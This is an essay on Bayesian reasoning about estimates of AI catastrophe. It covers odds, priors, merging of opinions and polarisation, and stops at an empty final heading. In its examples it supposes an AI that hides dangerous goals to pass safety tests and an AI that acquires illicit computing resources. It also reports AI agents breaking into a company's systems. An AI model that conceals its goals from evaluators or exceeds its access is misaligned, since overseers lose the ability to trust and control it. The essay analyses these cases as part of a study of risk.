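# Do prior beliefs, more than evidence, decide estimates of AI catastrophe?

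## What the question asks and how Bayesian updating works

AI researchers, executives and forecasters often estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This estimate is called p(doom), for "probability of doom". It is a credence, a degree of belief stated as a probability between 0 and 1, and the published figures cover nearly that whole range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists values from below 0.01%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to above 95%, for Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

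High estimates are common among people who work on these risks. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34.1%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Half the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. People who thought the danger negligible were unlikely to attend, so the median describes that field, not experts at large. The question also didn't specify a cause, so the answers include any risk attendees expect from pandemics or nuclear war, though AI presumably accounts for most of the total.

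LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind current AI. In October 2026 he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). That remark describes his attitude but doesn't give a probability. The estimate of below 0.01% attributed to him comes from undated lists, and Growiec and Prettner print it in a table but write "a confident 0%" in their text.

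### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Published figures are often answers to different questions. The two Anthropic estimates below come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and the figures for LeCun and the forecasting platform Metaculus come from Growiec and Prettner.

| Who and when | Figure | Outcome | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summit attendees (median), February 2026 | 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 |
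| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | over 10% | Human extinction from AI | within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | none given |
| Metaculus forecasters, March 2026 | about 3% | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | 2100 |
| Yann LeCun, undated | below 0.01% | "Doom", not further defined | none given |

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, make the same complaint about their own list of estimates, in which many experts name no timeframe and "doom" can mean extinction, disempowerment or some broader existential catastrophe. The details also change when others repeat the estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction within a few decades. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within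 the next decade" and a few lines later changes it to "by 2030".

Changing only the outcome in the question can change the answer a lot. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert in mid-2026 gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, but only 1% to 5%, depending on how fast AI advances, to one that kills over a tenth of humanity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts all 24 of its AI risks above 5% for "catastrophic harm", but its threshold for such harm is low by the standards of p(doom). As IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains, a million deaths would meet it, and so would $100 billion in losses with no deaths.

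Definitions account for much of the difference between headlines and some of the distance between LeCun and the Summit median. They cannot account for all of it, because people who answer the same question still end up far apart, as the Summit attendees did. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 88 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in short-range forecasting) answered the same question about AI-caused extinction by 2100, and the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, shows AI experts ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10 on the chance of extinction within about five years. People may also read the same wording differently. One Summit attendee put extinction itself below 10% and assigned most of the probability to disempowerment, while another would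 not count as disempowerment any future in which human preferences still carry major weight.

A stated percentage can also be a poor guide to belief because it may depend on how the question is asked. titotal quotes a survey in which 912 college graduates gave a median of 2% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the surveyors first showed people from the same sample the odds of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median became 1 in 30 million. titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the pull of whatever numbers are in view, and notes that at least one of the two medians must be wrong by orders of magnitude. Experts who have defended a figure for years may be harder to sway than the public, but some of the spread in any survey probably comes from effects like this.

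### Bayes' rule in odds form

Judging whether priors decide these estimates requires separating what a person believed at first from what the evidence added. Bayes' rule does this, as an everyday example shows.

Ruth wonders whether the family next door has gone on holiday. Before looking out of the window, she thinks there is a 20% chance that they have. This is her prior, the credence she holds before taking a given body of evidence into account. At nine in the evening she sees that their house is dark. She estimates that the probability of a dark house is 80% if the family is away and 10% if they are at home. Each of these numbers is a likelihood, the probability of a piece of evidence if a given hypothesis is true. The first divided by the second is the Bayes factor, here 8. Her credence after taking the dark house into account is her posterior.

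Bayes' rule gives the posterior for each hypothesis:

P(away | dark) = P(dark | away) × P(away) / P(dark)

P(home | dark) = P(dark | home) × P(home) / P(dark)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(dark), which is awkward to estimate, and leaves a statement about odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival:

**posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor**

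Ruth's 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 8 gives 2 to 1, or 67%.

Evidence can raise a very small prior but not a prior of exactly zero, because zero odds times any Bayes factor is still zero. A person at 0% could not update even after seeing the catastrophe begin, so it matters whether LeCun's figure is 0% or a positive number below 0.01%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit doubles the odds, so the dark house gave Ruth 3 bits of evidence. The effect of a bit on a percentage depends heavily on the starting point. One bit raises 50% to 67%, but 1% only to about 2%. Later evidence adds more bits, as long as each new likelihood takes into account what the person has already seen.

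Suppose Ruth's husband Tom starts at odds of 1 to 32, about 3%, because the family rarely travels, so he and Ruth are 3 bits apart. He sees the same dark house, agrees that it multiplies the odds by 8, and arrives at 1 to 4, or 20%. They are still 3 bits apart, but the gap between them in percentage points has grown from 17 to 47, even though they saw the same evidence and interpreted it the same way. Percentages are therefore a poor guide to whether evidence has brought two people closer.

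For any two people A and B, taking logarithms of the rule and subtracting one person's line from the other's gives:

log₂(posterior odds of A) − log₂(posterior odds of B) = [log₂(prior odds of A) − log₂(prior odds of B)] + [log₂(Bayes factor of A) − log₂(Bayes factor of B)]

The left side is the gap in odds, measured in bits. The first bracket is the part of that gap present at the start, and the second is the part that came with the evidence.

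The Summit median of 25% is 11.7 bits above 0.01%. The Summit answers span 8.5 bits from lowest to highest, and the middle half of them spans only 2.6. Changing the format of the public survey moved its median by 19 bits, more than any of these distances, although it gave respondents no new information about AI.

### Starting points, information and readings

The second bracket combines differences in how people read the same evidence with differences in what evidence they have. Suppose Tom knows that the family goes to bed early, so he puts the probability of a dark house at 40% even if they are at home. His Bayes factor is then 2 where Ruth's is 8, which adds 2 bits to the gap. Suppose also that only Ruth saw suitcases go into the car that morning, which either of them would count as a factor of 4. That adds another 2 bits. Of the 7 bits now between them, 3 come from different starting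 points, 2 from different readings of the same dark house, and 2 from information that Tom lacks.

The practical difference is whether talking can narrow the gap. Once Ruth mentions the suitcases, the gap falls to 5 bits. Telling Tom about the dark house does nothing, since he has already seen it. Robert Aumann proved a much stronger result for people who share a common prior, meaning they start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have observed.

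Priors, information and ways of reading evidence are harder to separate than the arithmetic suggests. Tom's belief about bedtimes determines how he reads the evidence, but it is also information, since he got it from years of living next door and Ruth may well adopt it if he explains it. His 3% is likewise based on past summers. A prior is only prior to some particular body of evidence, and it can rest on earlier evidence. Someone's p(doom) from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, for example, already reflected a lifetime of reading about technology, accidents and economics. And if Tom had valued the suitcases differently from Ruth, the division between information and reading of the evidence would depend on whose valuation one used.

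Estimates of AI catastrophe have a further complication, which is that they rest on several credences at once. Growiec and Prettner write p(doom) as

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives in the period, p₂ that it then takes over the important decisions, p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing, and p₄ that an AI with good goals at first cannot be corrected when they later go wrong. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Setting all four to 50% yields 19%. Setting the first to 20% and the others to 10% yields 0.38%. No single input differs by much more than 3 bits between the two cases, yet the results are about 6 bits apart. Agreement on the total can be just as misleading: certain arrival, a 30% chance of takeover, a 30% chance of bad goals and a 50% chance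 of uncorrectable ones also come to about 20%. These inputs are Growiec and Prettner's own illustrations, since they knew of no survey that had asked experts for them. Still, they show that "a different prior" may mean a moderate difference at each of several steps and not one stark difference about doom.

### Two claims that can come apart

The idea that priors decide these estimates combines two claims. The first is that evidence has moved people little from their priors, which depends on the size of each person's Bayes factor. The second is that differing priors explain most of the gap between people's estimates, which depends on the two brackets in the formula.

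The second can be true without the first. Suppose one person starts at odds of 1 to 16 (6%) and another at 1 to 4,096 (0.02%), and both see evidence that they agree multiplies the odds by 64. They end at 80% and 1.5%. The evidence greatly raised both estimates, but their odds still differ by a factor of 256 (8 bits), and that difference comes entirely from their priors.

People's estimates can also stay close to their priors even when priors don't explain why the estimates differ. Suppose two people both start at 10%. One reads the evidence as doubling the odds and ends at 18%, while the other reads it as halving them and ends at 5%. Neither has moved far, but their final odds differ by a factor of four (2 bits), and none of that difference comes from their priors.

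This independence does not hold for very large gaps. If evidence has moved the holder of a 0.01% estimate and the median Summit attendee by no more than 2 bits each, it can explain at most 4 of the 11.7 bits between them, and priors must account for the rest. The middle half of Summit attendees spans 2.6 bits, and modest differences in reading could explain that entire range. So the answer may depend on which two people one compares. Finding it also requires knowing where each of them started, and few people wrote down their credence before the evidence came in.

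### What "no track record" means

People on all sides accept that nobody has yet observed the event in question. Growiec and Prettner find no historical precedent, nor even a close analogy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who thinks the extinction scenarios are absurd, agrees that superintelligence does not exist yet, though he adds that it presumably will eventually. He was responding to a television interview about extinction by 2030 (Marcus 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). Researchers can study plenty of AI systems, some of which outdo people at particular tasks, but they have no case of an AI that far exceeds human ability across the board, whether it ended well or badly.

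There is still some evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what people had asked of them, inside badly built enclosures, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". He also said that many AI labs do not understand cybersecurity. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had made the same criticism that week and had given it as one of the main reasons AI may do great harm. In Bayesian terms, LeCun and the researcher disagree about how much more probable such failures are in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that is not. Ruth and Tom could settle a question like that by counting dark evenings over several summers, but nobody can count how often a break-in by AI agents came before a catastrophe, so the likelihoods have to come from theory or analogy.

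A record of outcomes would also make the starting points matter less. If a postcard arrives from the neighbours and Ruth and Tom both give it a Bayes factor of 1,000, they move from 67% and 20% to above 99%. They remain 3 bits apart, but the gap no longer affects what they should do. Nothing comparable has happened with AI. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence, because most accounts of the danger concern systems that do not exist yet. If someone thinks that a catastrophe this century, if one is coming, had only a 2% chance of arriving by now, they should treat survival to date as a Bayes factor of 0.98, or about 0.03 bits toward safety.

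Even a long record of past events can leave out the kind of event being estimated. titotal takes a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, whose death tolls follow a regular statistical curve, and extends the curve to the whole human population. This gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking that figure seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven. A similar list of deaths from AI would have far fewer entries. It would probably also give a very low estimate, but that estimate would describe today's AI.

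## The case that priors decide the estimates

Estimates of p(doom) may preserve the assumptions people began with, because there is no record of outcomes to correct them. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that experts often fall back on best guesses. Grey and Segerie add that no standard method exists for calculating p(doom), so each person's figure reflects their view of timelines, governance and the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend). Thin evidence alone doesn't show that priors explain the disagreement. The stronger argument starts from cases where people share their evidence and agree about what it means.

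### Why agreeing about the evidence doesn't close the gap

Suppose Anna puts the probability of a catastrophe at 25% and Carl puts it at 0.1%. If they agree on the Bayes factor of everything they learn afterwards, the ratio of their odds stays the same, as in the example of Ruth and Tom's dark house.

Anna starts at 1 to 3 and Carl at 1 to 999. Her odds are 333 times his both before and after the evidence, however strong it is. Their percentages behave quite differently:

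| Agreed Bayes factor | Anna | Carl | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/1,000 | 0.03% | 0.0001% | 0.03 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 |
| 55 | 94.8% | 5.2% | 89.6 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 50% | 49.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9997% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

A factor of 1,000 is strong evidence, equivalent to about ten independent observations that are each twice as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. It makes Anna almost certain but leaves Carl at even odds. Two people's percentages converge only when the evidence is strong enough to push both towards the same end of the scale, and getting Carl to 99% would take a factor of about 100,000.

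A commenter in a forum debate about Yudkowsky's pessimism wrote that if Yudkowsky had a prior of 80% and the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog had one of 0.2%, it would be fine for them to end at 99% and 5% after seeing the same evidence. The commenter invented these figures, so they are not evidence of where either man started. In the example, Yudkowsky's odds go from 4:1 to 99:1, a Bayes factor of 24.75, and the blogger's go from 1:499 to 1:19, a factor of about 26. Both give the evidence about the same weight, so essentially the whole gap between their final estimates, about 11 bits, comes from their priors.

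The two people who ended at 99% and 5% agree about how strong the evidence is, so the gap between their estimates comes from their priors. Someone who saw only the final estimates might think one of them had misread the evidence. For each estimate to have also stayed near its prior, the evidence would need a Bayes factor close to 1.

### Thin evidence in other fields

Astrobiologists have faced a similar problem in estimating how easily life starts from a single case, Earth. Life appeared here within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming cool enough for it, and many people took this as a sign that life starts easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, built a simple model and found that the choice of prior had "a dominant influence" on the answer. Life's early start was evidence that life is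 common, but under plausible priors it was also consistent with an arbitrarily low chance of life arising.

A follow-up, *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), traced some of this sensitivity to arbitrary choices about the range of values covered by a commonly used prior. With a prior designed to avoid such choices, the evidence favoured life being common by a factor of at least 3, provided that conditions like the early Earth's occur and last elsewhere. Better statistical work therefore drew some evidence from the single case, but a factor of 3 is still small. It raises an estimate of 50% to 75%, and an estimate of 1% to only about 3%.

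Research on AI consciousness has run into the same difficulty. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines many indicators into a probability that a given system is conscious, and its results depend heavily on the prior probability. The average prior is about 17% in the baseline setting and 90% in the high setting. On those averages, switching from baseline to high multiplies the prior odds by 45 without any new evidence. The ranking of the systems stayed the same under every prior, because the researchers gave all systems the same prior and only the evidence could make their results differ. Something similar may hold for AI risk. Anna and Carl could agree that one way of building AI has ten times the odds of catastrophe of another, while their odds for each still differ by a factor of 333.

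### Why priors are supposed to wash out

The standard Bayesian answer to worries about priors is that enough shared data will outweigh them. In *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, Vovk (2007) traces the idea back at least to Bruno de Finetti in 1937 and says that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins were apparently the first to prove a general result. Their 1962 paper, *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*, concerns two people who start with different priors, see the same sequence of observations and update by Bayes' rule.

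The theorem needs two conditions. First, any event with a positive probability for one person must have a positive probability for the other. Mathematicians call this mutual absolute continuity, which Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe as agreement on what events are possible. Second, the shared data must continue without end.

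Let dₙ be the largest difference between the two people's probabilities for any event after n observations. Under these conditions, each person should assign probability 1 to dₙ shrinking to zero. The proof in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two people initially assigned to the data seen so far. That ratio settles at a finite, positive number. Since dₙ depends on how far the ratio is still expected to move, it goes to zero as the ratio settles. As the two people's predictions become the same, new observations stop favouring either person's predictions.

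This is compatible with a fixed odds gap, because the theorem guarantees that probabilities will converge, not odds. Anna's odds can stay 333 times Carl's forever while both their probabilities approach 100%, or both approach 0%.

The theorem gives no general guide to how long merging takes. QuantEcon simulates two people who watch flips of a coin with an unknown bias, one of whom initially expects heads about 11% of the time and the other 89%. Across 80 simulated coins, the average dₙ was still 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000. It fell most slowly for coins that almost never landed heads, which one of the two had considered very unlikely. These figures measure disagreement over whichever statement about the entire future the two dispute most. They agree much sooner about the next flip, where 600 observations bring them to within about one percentage point. But those observations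 all come from the same coin, and nobody can observe repeated arrivals of superhuman AI before estimating how the first will go. Disagreement needn't shrink steadily either. QuantEcon also gives a small example in which both people should expect the first observation to increase it.

*Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, also states explicitly that the theorem requires the evidence to eventually settle every event in question. The question of extinction by 2100 is settled only when extinction happens or 2101 arrives. The theorem guarantees agreement by then, which doesn't help anyone decide what to do beforehand.

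The requirement that neither person rule out what the other allows is also stricter than it sounds. It fails if one person gives an event 0% and another gives it 0.0001%, though estimates as far apart as 1% and 99% can satisfy it. Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not demand the condition, partly because when there are enough possibilities, some must get probability zero. They also prove that under a somewhat weaker condition, a person can be certain only that the two will either reach consensus or polarise. In QuantEcon's most extreme example, one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time, the other is certain of 75%, and no number of flips changes either view. According to *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025), merging results have force because they require some shared modelling assumptions. People who disagree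 about AI may not share such assumptions.

### Non-canonical probabilities

The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that priors about AI catastrophe will persist despite any amount of ordinary evidence. It assumes a perfect Bayesian reasoner with unlimited computing power, so the argument doesn't rest on human bias.

The author calls a probability canonical if it is stable across reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike is canonical, even though nobody has watched one happen. Astronomers agree on orbital mechanics, and routine observations bear directly on whether an asteroid's path will cross the Earth's, so two astronomers with very different priors would soon reach nearly the same narrow estimate.

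The author argues that, for AI, people disagree about the mechanism itself. Under one model, AI systems will deceive their makers and eventually cause a disaster, while under another, institutions will adapt and keep AI safe. Until a deceptive system can act on its hidden aims, it looks much like a system with good aims. If both models predict the history of AI so far equally well, that history has a Bayes factor of about 1 and leaves the priors roughly unchanged. The author calls this evidential screening.

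The author borrows the term "partial identification" from the economist Charles Manski, who uses it for a related problem in econometrics. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) defines identification problems as those that do not diminish as the sample grows. The paper makes this point about missing data, not p(doom), but a survey illustrates the logic. If 40% of people refuse to answer a yes-or-no question and half of the rest say yes, the true share of yes could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Surveying ten times as many people would not narrow that range if the refusal rate stayed the same. Narrowing it takes a different kind of data or an assumption about the people who refused. On the essay's account, another safe year of AI is like more answers from people who were willing to respond, in that it adds data without narrowing the range.

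The essay traces the priors to people's frameworks, which it compares to programming languages. Each language makes some explanations short to write and others long, and a common rule in algorithmic information theory gives shorter explanations higher prior probability. A worldview built around misaligned AI makes disaster easy to describe, while one built around institutions and medical-style trade-offs makes safety easy to describe. The essay uses Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom to represent these worldviews. Bostrom is an awkward choice because the paper of his that it discusses takes p(doom) as an input and works through values from 1% to 99%.

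The author argues that averaging over many models may not soften the effect much, because a change of framework shifts the weight on whole clusters of models at once. Suppose the high-risk models together imply an 80% chance of catastrophe and the low-risk models 1%, and the evidence favours neither cluster. A framework that favours the high-risk cluster by 8 to 1 yields an average of 71%, and one that favours the low-risk cluster by 8 to 1 yields 10%. If the ratios are 1,000 to 1 instead, the averages are 80% and 1%, almost the same as the clusters' own estimates.

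Translating between two programming languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, so the two frameworks' priors can differ only by a bounded factor. The author expects the number of bits to be massive for rival views of AI but doesn't measure it for any actual pair of views. Without a measurement, the argument shows that a large inherited gap is possible but doesn't show that the gap between any two real people is inherited.

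### Where the argument fails

Critics of the essay reply that everyday knowledge of algorithms, economics and politics already provides plenty of evidence. The argument has weak points even if these critics are wrong.

The claim that priors would survive a thousand years of safe AI holds only if none of the AI in those years could have caused the catastrophe, or if the disaster model doesn't predict when it would happen. Suppose instead that the model gives a 1% chance of catastrophe in each year after AI surpasses people. A thousand safe years after that point would have a probability of about 1 in 23,000 under the disaster model and close to 1 under its rival. This would lower Anna's estimate from 25% to about 0.001%.

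Permanent screening is mathematically possible. *Merging and testing opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) describes opinions that agree about every finite history but differ about infinite ones, so data support them equally forever. Some definitions of existential catastrophe come close to this. The essay points out that nobody can confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential" from any finite stretch of history, because recovery might come later. Extinction by 2100, however, is a fact about a finite history, so models that give it different probabilities must differ somewhere in what they predict before 2101. In practice, it matters whether they differ early enough, in the warning signs they predict.

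The author also considers evidence that people read in opposite directions. If a new AI model finds a large number of unknown software flaws, people using one framework take this as proof that capabilities are outrunning control, and they raise their estimate of the risk. People using the other take it as a warning that will prompt regulators to act, and they lower theirs. A run of such events would push the two estimates apart. This is hard to reconcile with evidential screening, because evidence that both models predict equally well has a Bayes factor of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's estimate. If the news moves people's estimates in opposite directions, the extra distance between them comes from different readings of the news. Nielsen and Stewart show that shared evidence can polarise two people about an event only if one person's Bayes factor is above 1 and the other's is below it.

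Someone who thinks that priors decide the estimates could answer that when people read the same evidence differently, it is often because they have different priors about something else. Another of Nielsen and Stewart's examples illustrates how this can happen. Two people agree that a coin is fair but disagree about an unrelated proposition, which one thinks 10% likely and the other 90%. Both give a 50% chance that the coin and the proposition will "match", meaning heads and true, or tails and false. The coin lands heads, so a match now requires the proposition to be true, and their answers become 10% and 90%. Their Bayes factors for the same coin flip are 1/9 and 9, which account for the whole new gap of 6.3 bits, but the factors differ only because the two people already disagreed about the proposition.

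In the software example, the underlying disagreement is about whether alarming events lead governments to act. People can check that belief against how governments responded to earlier alarms, so evidence can still count for or against an interpretation that depends on a prior.

Evidential screening fails when rival models predict different warning signs, as the author accepts. The essay proposes that people with opposing views agree in advance on an observable precursor of catastrophe and on which way it should move their estimates. One of its examples is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Suppose Anna and Carl agree that this has a 60% chance of happening within five years if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if not. Seeing it would multiply both their odds of catastrophe by 6. Not seeing it in those five years would be evidence of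 safety and would multiply their odds by 0.44.

Such agreements would let evidence change the estimates substantially, but priors would still influence them. One sighting would take Anna from 25% to 67% and Carl from 0.1% to only 0.6%. Four independent signs of the same strength would bring them to 99.8% and 56%. Carl would then have good reason to treat AI as an emergency, although his odds would still be 1/333 of Anna's.

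## The case that evidence is ample and read differently

Anna and Carl kept disagreeing because they started with different priors and interpreted all later evidence the same way. People who hold the opposing view think real disputes about AI are rarely like this. They think people already have more than enough evidence to outweigh any ordinary prior, and that estimates differ because people interpret that evidence differently.

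### Evidence from the rest of the world

A critic of *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* made this case in a comment on the essay. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet that no meteor has ever hit see one the size of the Moon heading straight for them. They know physics and geology, so it would be absurd to tell them that their chance of extinction is unknowable. The critic thinks the same holds for AI. What people know about algorithms, economics and geopolitics bears on the risk, and when they argue about it, they propose models of how the world works and test each other's models against other parts of the world.

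Evolution is another source of evidence. In a separate forum debate, one participant pointed out that human brains can do astrophysics and category theory, although evolution never selected for either. This suggests that general intelligence can arise as a by-product of solving other problems.

The essay's author agreed about the meteor but replied that a large amount of data helps only if rival theories predict it differently. The critic also argued that a reasoner with unlimited patience could simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence, atom by atom, and count how many survived. The author answered that unlimited computing power cannot supply missing data, and that even a perfect forecast of every atom would not settle whether the result counted as "doom".

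The point about missing data looks weak here. The simulation would mainly need the laws of physics and a rough range of starting conditions. People already know a good deal about both, but they can't do the calculation. That is a problem for the critic too, because evidence that would settle the question for an ideal reasoner may be of little use to people who can't work out what it implies.

A similar argument took place in a forum thread about whether a 5% chance of doom counts as low. One commenter suggested that people's starting priors were a significant hidden source of disagreement. Another replied, "I don't think this is a priors game." The second commenter argued that they and a researcher with a different view both had lots of information, so their opinions would probably have converged if they had been reasoning optimally from different priors. The commenter also disliked the explanation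 because it lets people avoid finding out why others disagree with them.

That inference needs two assumptions. The information must be strong, and both people must read it in roughly the same way.

### How strong everyday evidence can be

The usual argument for the first assumption comes from Xu's *Strong evidence is common*. Someone once asked Xu his name, and he said "Mark Xu". Before he spoke, the odds that a stranger had that name were at best 1 to 1,000,000. Xu guesses that afterwards the person would have bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's licence said "Mark Xu". His answer therefore multiplied the odds by 20 million, or about 24 bits of evidence. Xu thinks that reading the name of a country's capital on Wikipedia, or hearing someone say that they can juggle, has a similarly large effect.

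Compared with this, the priors in the AI debate are not extreme. Evidence of catastrophe as strong as Xu's introduction would raise an estimate from 0.01% to 99.95%. Equally strong evidence of safety would lower one from 95% to about one in a million. Given the same evidence, the odds gap between two people with these priors would remain, as it did for Anna and Carl, but it would no longer matter much.

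Evidence about AI may not be that strong, however. In a discussion of Xu's post, Marcello Herreshoff argued that huge Bayes factors mostly occur when evidence picks out one possibility from a great many, and much less often when it makes an already plausible hypothesis nearly certain. If one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfect forgery, no driver's licence can raise confidence that someone is who they claim to be above 99.9%. People already take the hypothesis of AI catastrophe seriously, so the evidence still needed is the rarer kind.

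Another reader noted that strong evidence is rarely independent. Hearing Xu give his name to a second person would multiply the odds that it is his real name by 10 at most, because nearly anything that explains the first introduction also explains the second. Facts about algorithms and economics may overlap too, so a long list of them could be much weaker evidence than it appears.

*Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's post, gives the most useful counterexample. Someone asks the author, "Are you evil?", and the author says no. If the odds of evil were 1 to 10 beforehand and are still above 1 to 20 afterwards, the answer provided less than 1 bit of evidence. The denial is weak evidence because good and evil people alike deny being evil, whereas hardly anyone who isn't called Mark Xu introduces himself as Mark Xu.

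### Good behaviour that both sides expected

An AI system that behaves well in safety tests could be either kind of evidence. Suppose Paul thinks alignment is easy and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, while Nora thinks it is hard and says 60%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a catastrophe will happen only if AI systems have dangerous goals.

Nora and Paul agree that a safe AI would pass a year of tests 90% of the time, and that an AI with dangerous goals would pass 90% of the time if it hid those goals and 10% of the time if it didn't. They disagree about how likely a dangerous AI is to hide its goals. Nora, who expects capable systems to behave well under observation, says 90%, and Paul says 10%. If a catastrophe is coming, the likelihood of a pass is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% for Paul and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% for Nora.

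| | Paul | Nora |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of a pass if AI is safe | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a pass if a catastrophe is coming | 18% | 82% |
| Bayes factor of a pass | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Posterior after a pass | 2.2% | 58% |
| Posterior after a failure | 48% | 73% |

Averaging over both hypotheses, Paul had given the AI an 83% chance of passing and Nora 85%, so neither is surprised when it passes. Yet the result cuts Paul's odds of catastrophe to a fifth and barely changes Nora's. Her odds were 13.5 times his before the tests and are 61.5 times his afterwards, so the gap has grown from 3.8 bits to 5.9.

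The extra 2.2 bits don't depend on Paul's and Nora's priors. If both had started at 20%, the same test result would have left Paul at 4.8% and Nora at 19%.

A failed test would have brought them closer, to 48% and 73%, a gap of only 1.6 bits. Nora cannot treat every outcome as confirming her view, because her two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, average exactly 60%, her prior. Dorst notes in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian theory requires a person's current opinion to equal their own estimate of their future rational opinion, but rejects this requirement and argues that predictable polarisation can be rational. Under the standard theory, a person who expects to become more worried whether the tests go well or badly has made a mistake.

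Whether dangerous systems hide their goals is a crux for Nora, meaning that the answer would change her estimate. If she and Paul learned for certain that such systems don't, the passed tests would bring her estimate to 14% and his to 1.2%. If they learned that such systems always do, the tests would be uninformative and their estimates would return to 60% and 10%. In both cases, the gap between them would return to the 3.8 bits they started with.

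### How the same evidence can move people in opposite directions

Paul and Nora both lowered their estimates, but by very different amounts. People can also move in opposite directions without either making an error, as in Nielsen and Stewart's coin example. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two spectators, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both can see that white is ahead. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

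Jern and colleagues worked out when this can happen between two people who agree about what affects what in a situation. If the other things they disagree about can affect the evidence only through the hypothesis, they must give the evidence the same Bayes factor and will move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions when another factor, such as who is playing white, affects the evidence by a separate route. For Paul and Nora, that factor is concealment, which affects test results but not whether the AI is dangerous.

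In a well-known 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Each side came away more convinced of what it already believed, and psychologists have often cited this as a clear case of bias. But Jern and colleagues show that a good Bayesian could have done the same if they assumed that researchers tend to find what they already believe and that most experts held the opposite view. This doesn't prove that the participants reasoned that way, but it means that polarisation alone is poor evidence of irrationality, including when AI researchers draw opposite lessons from one incident.

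Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, proves that people can polarise on every question at once. Earlier work had seemed to show that they could polarise on one question only if they were uncertain about some side issue. In his example, one person thinks the liberal position is 62.5% likely to be right on the economy and equally likely to be right on immigration. Another gives it 37.5% on each. Both then learn that the right answers are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. The first person's estimate rises to 75% on both issues, and the second's falls to 25%.

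AI risk has pairs of questions like this, such as whether alignment is hard and whether institutions are incompetent. If people with these starting credences learned only that the two answers match, the pessimist would become more pessimistic about both and the optimist more optimistic about both. However, Danenberg also proves that a single piece of evidence cannot polarise two people who agree on its likelihoods, under the strictest definition of polarisation, which also covers combinations of answers.

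### When endless data does not bring agreement

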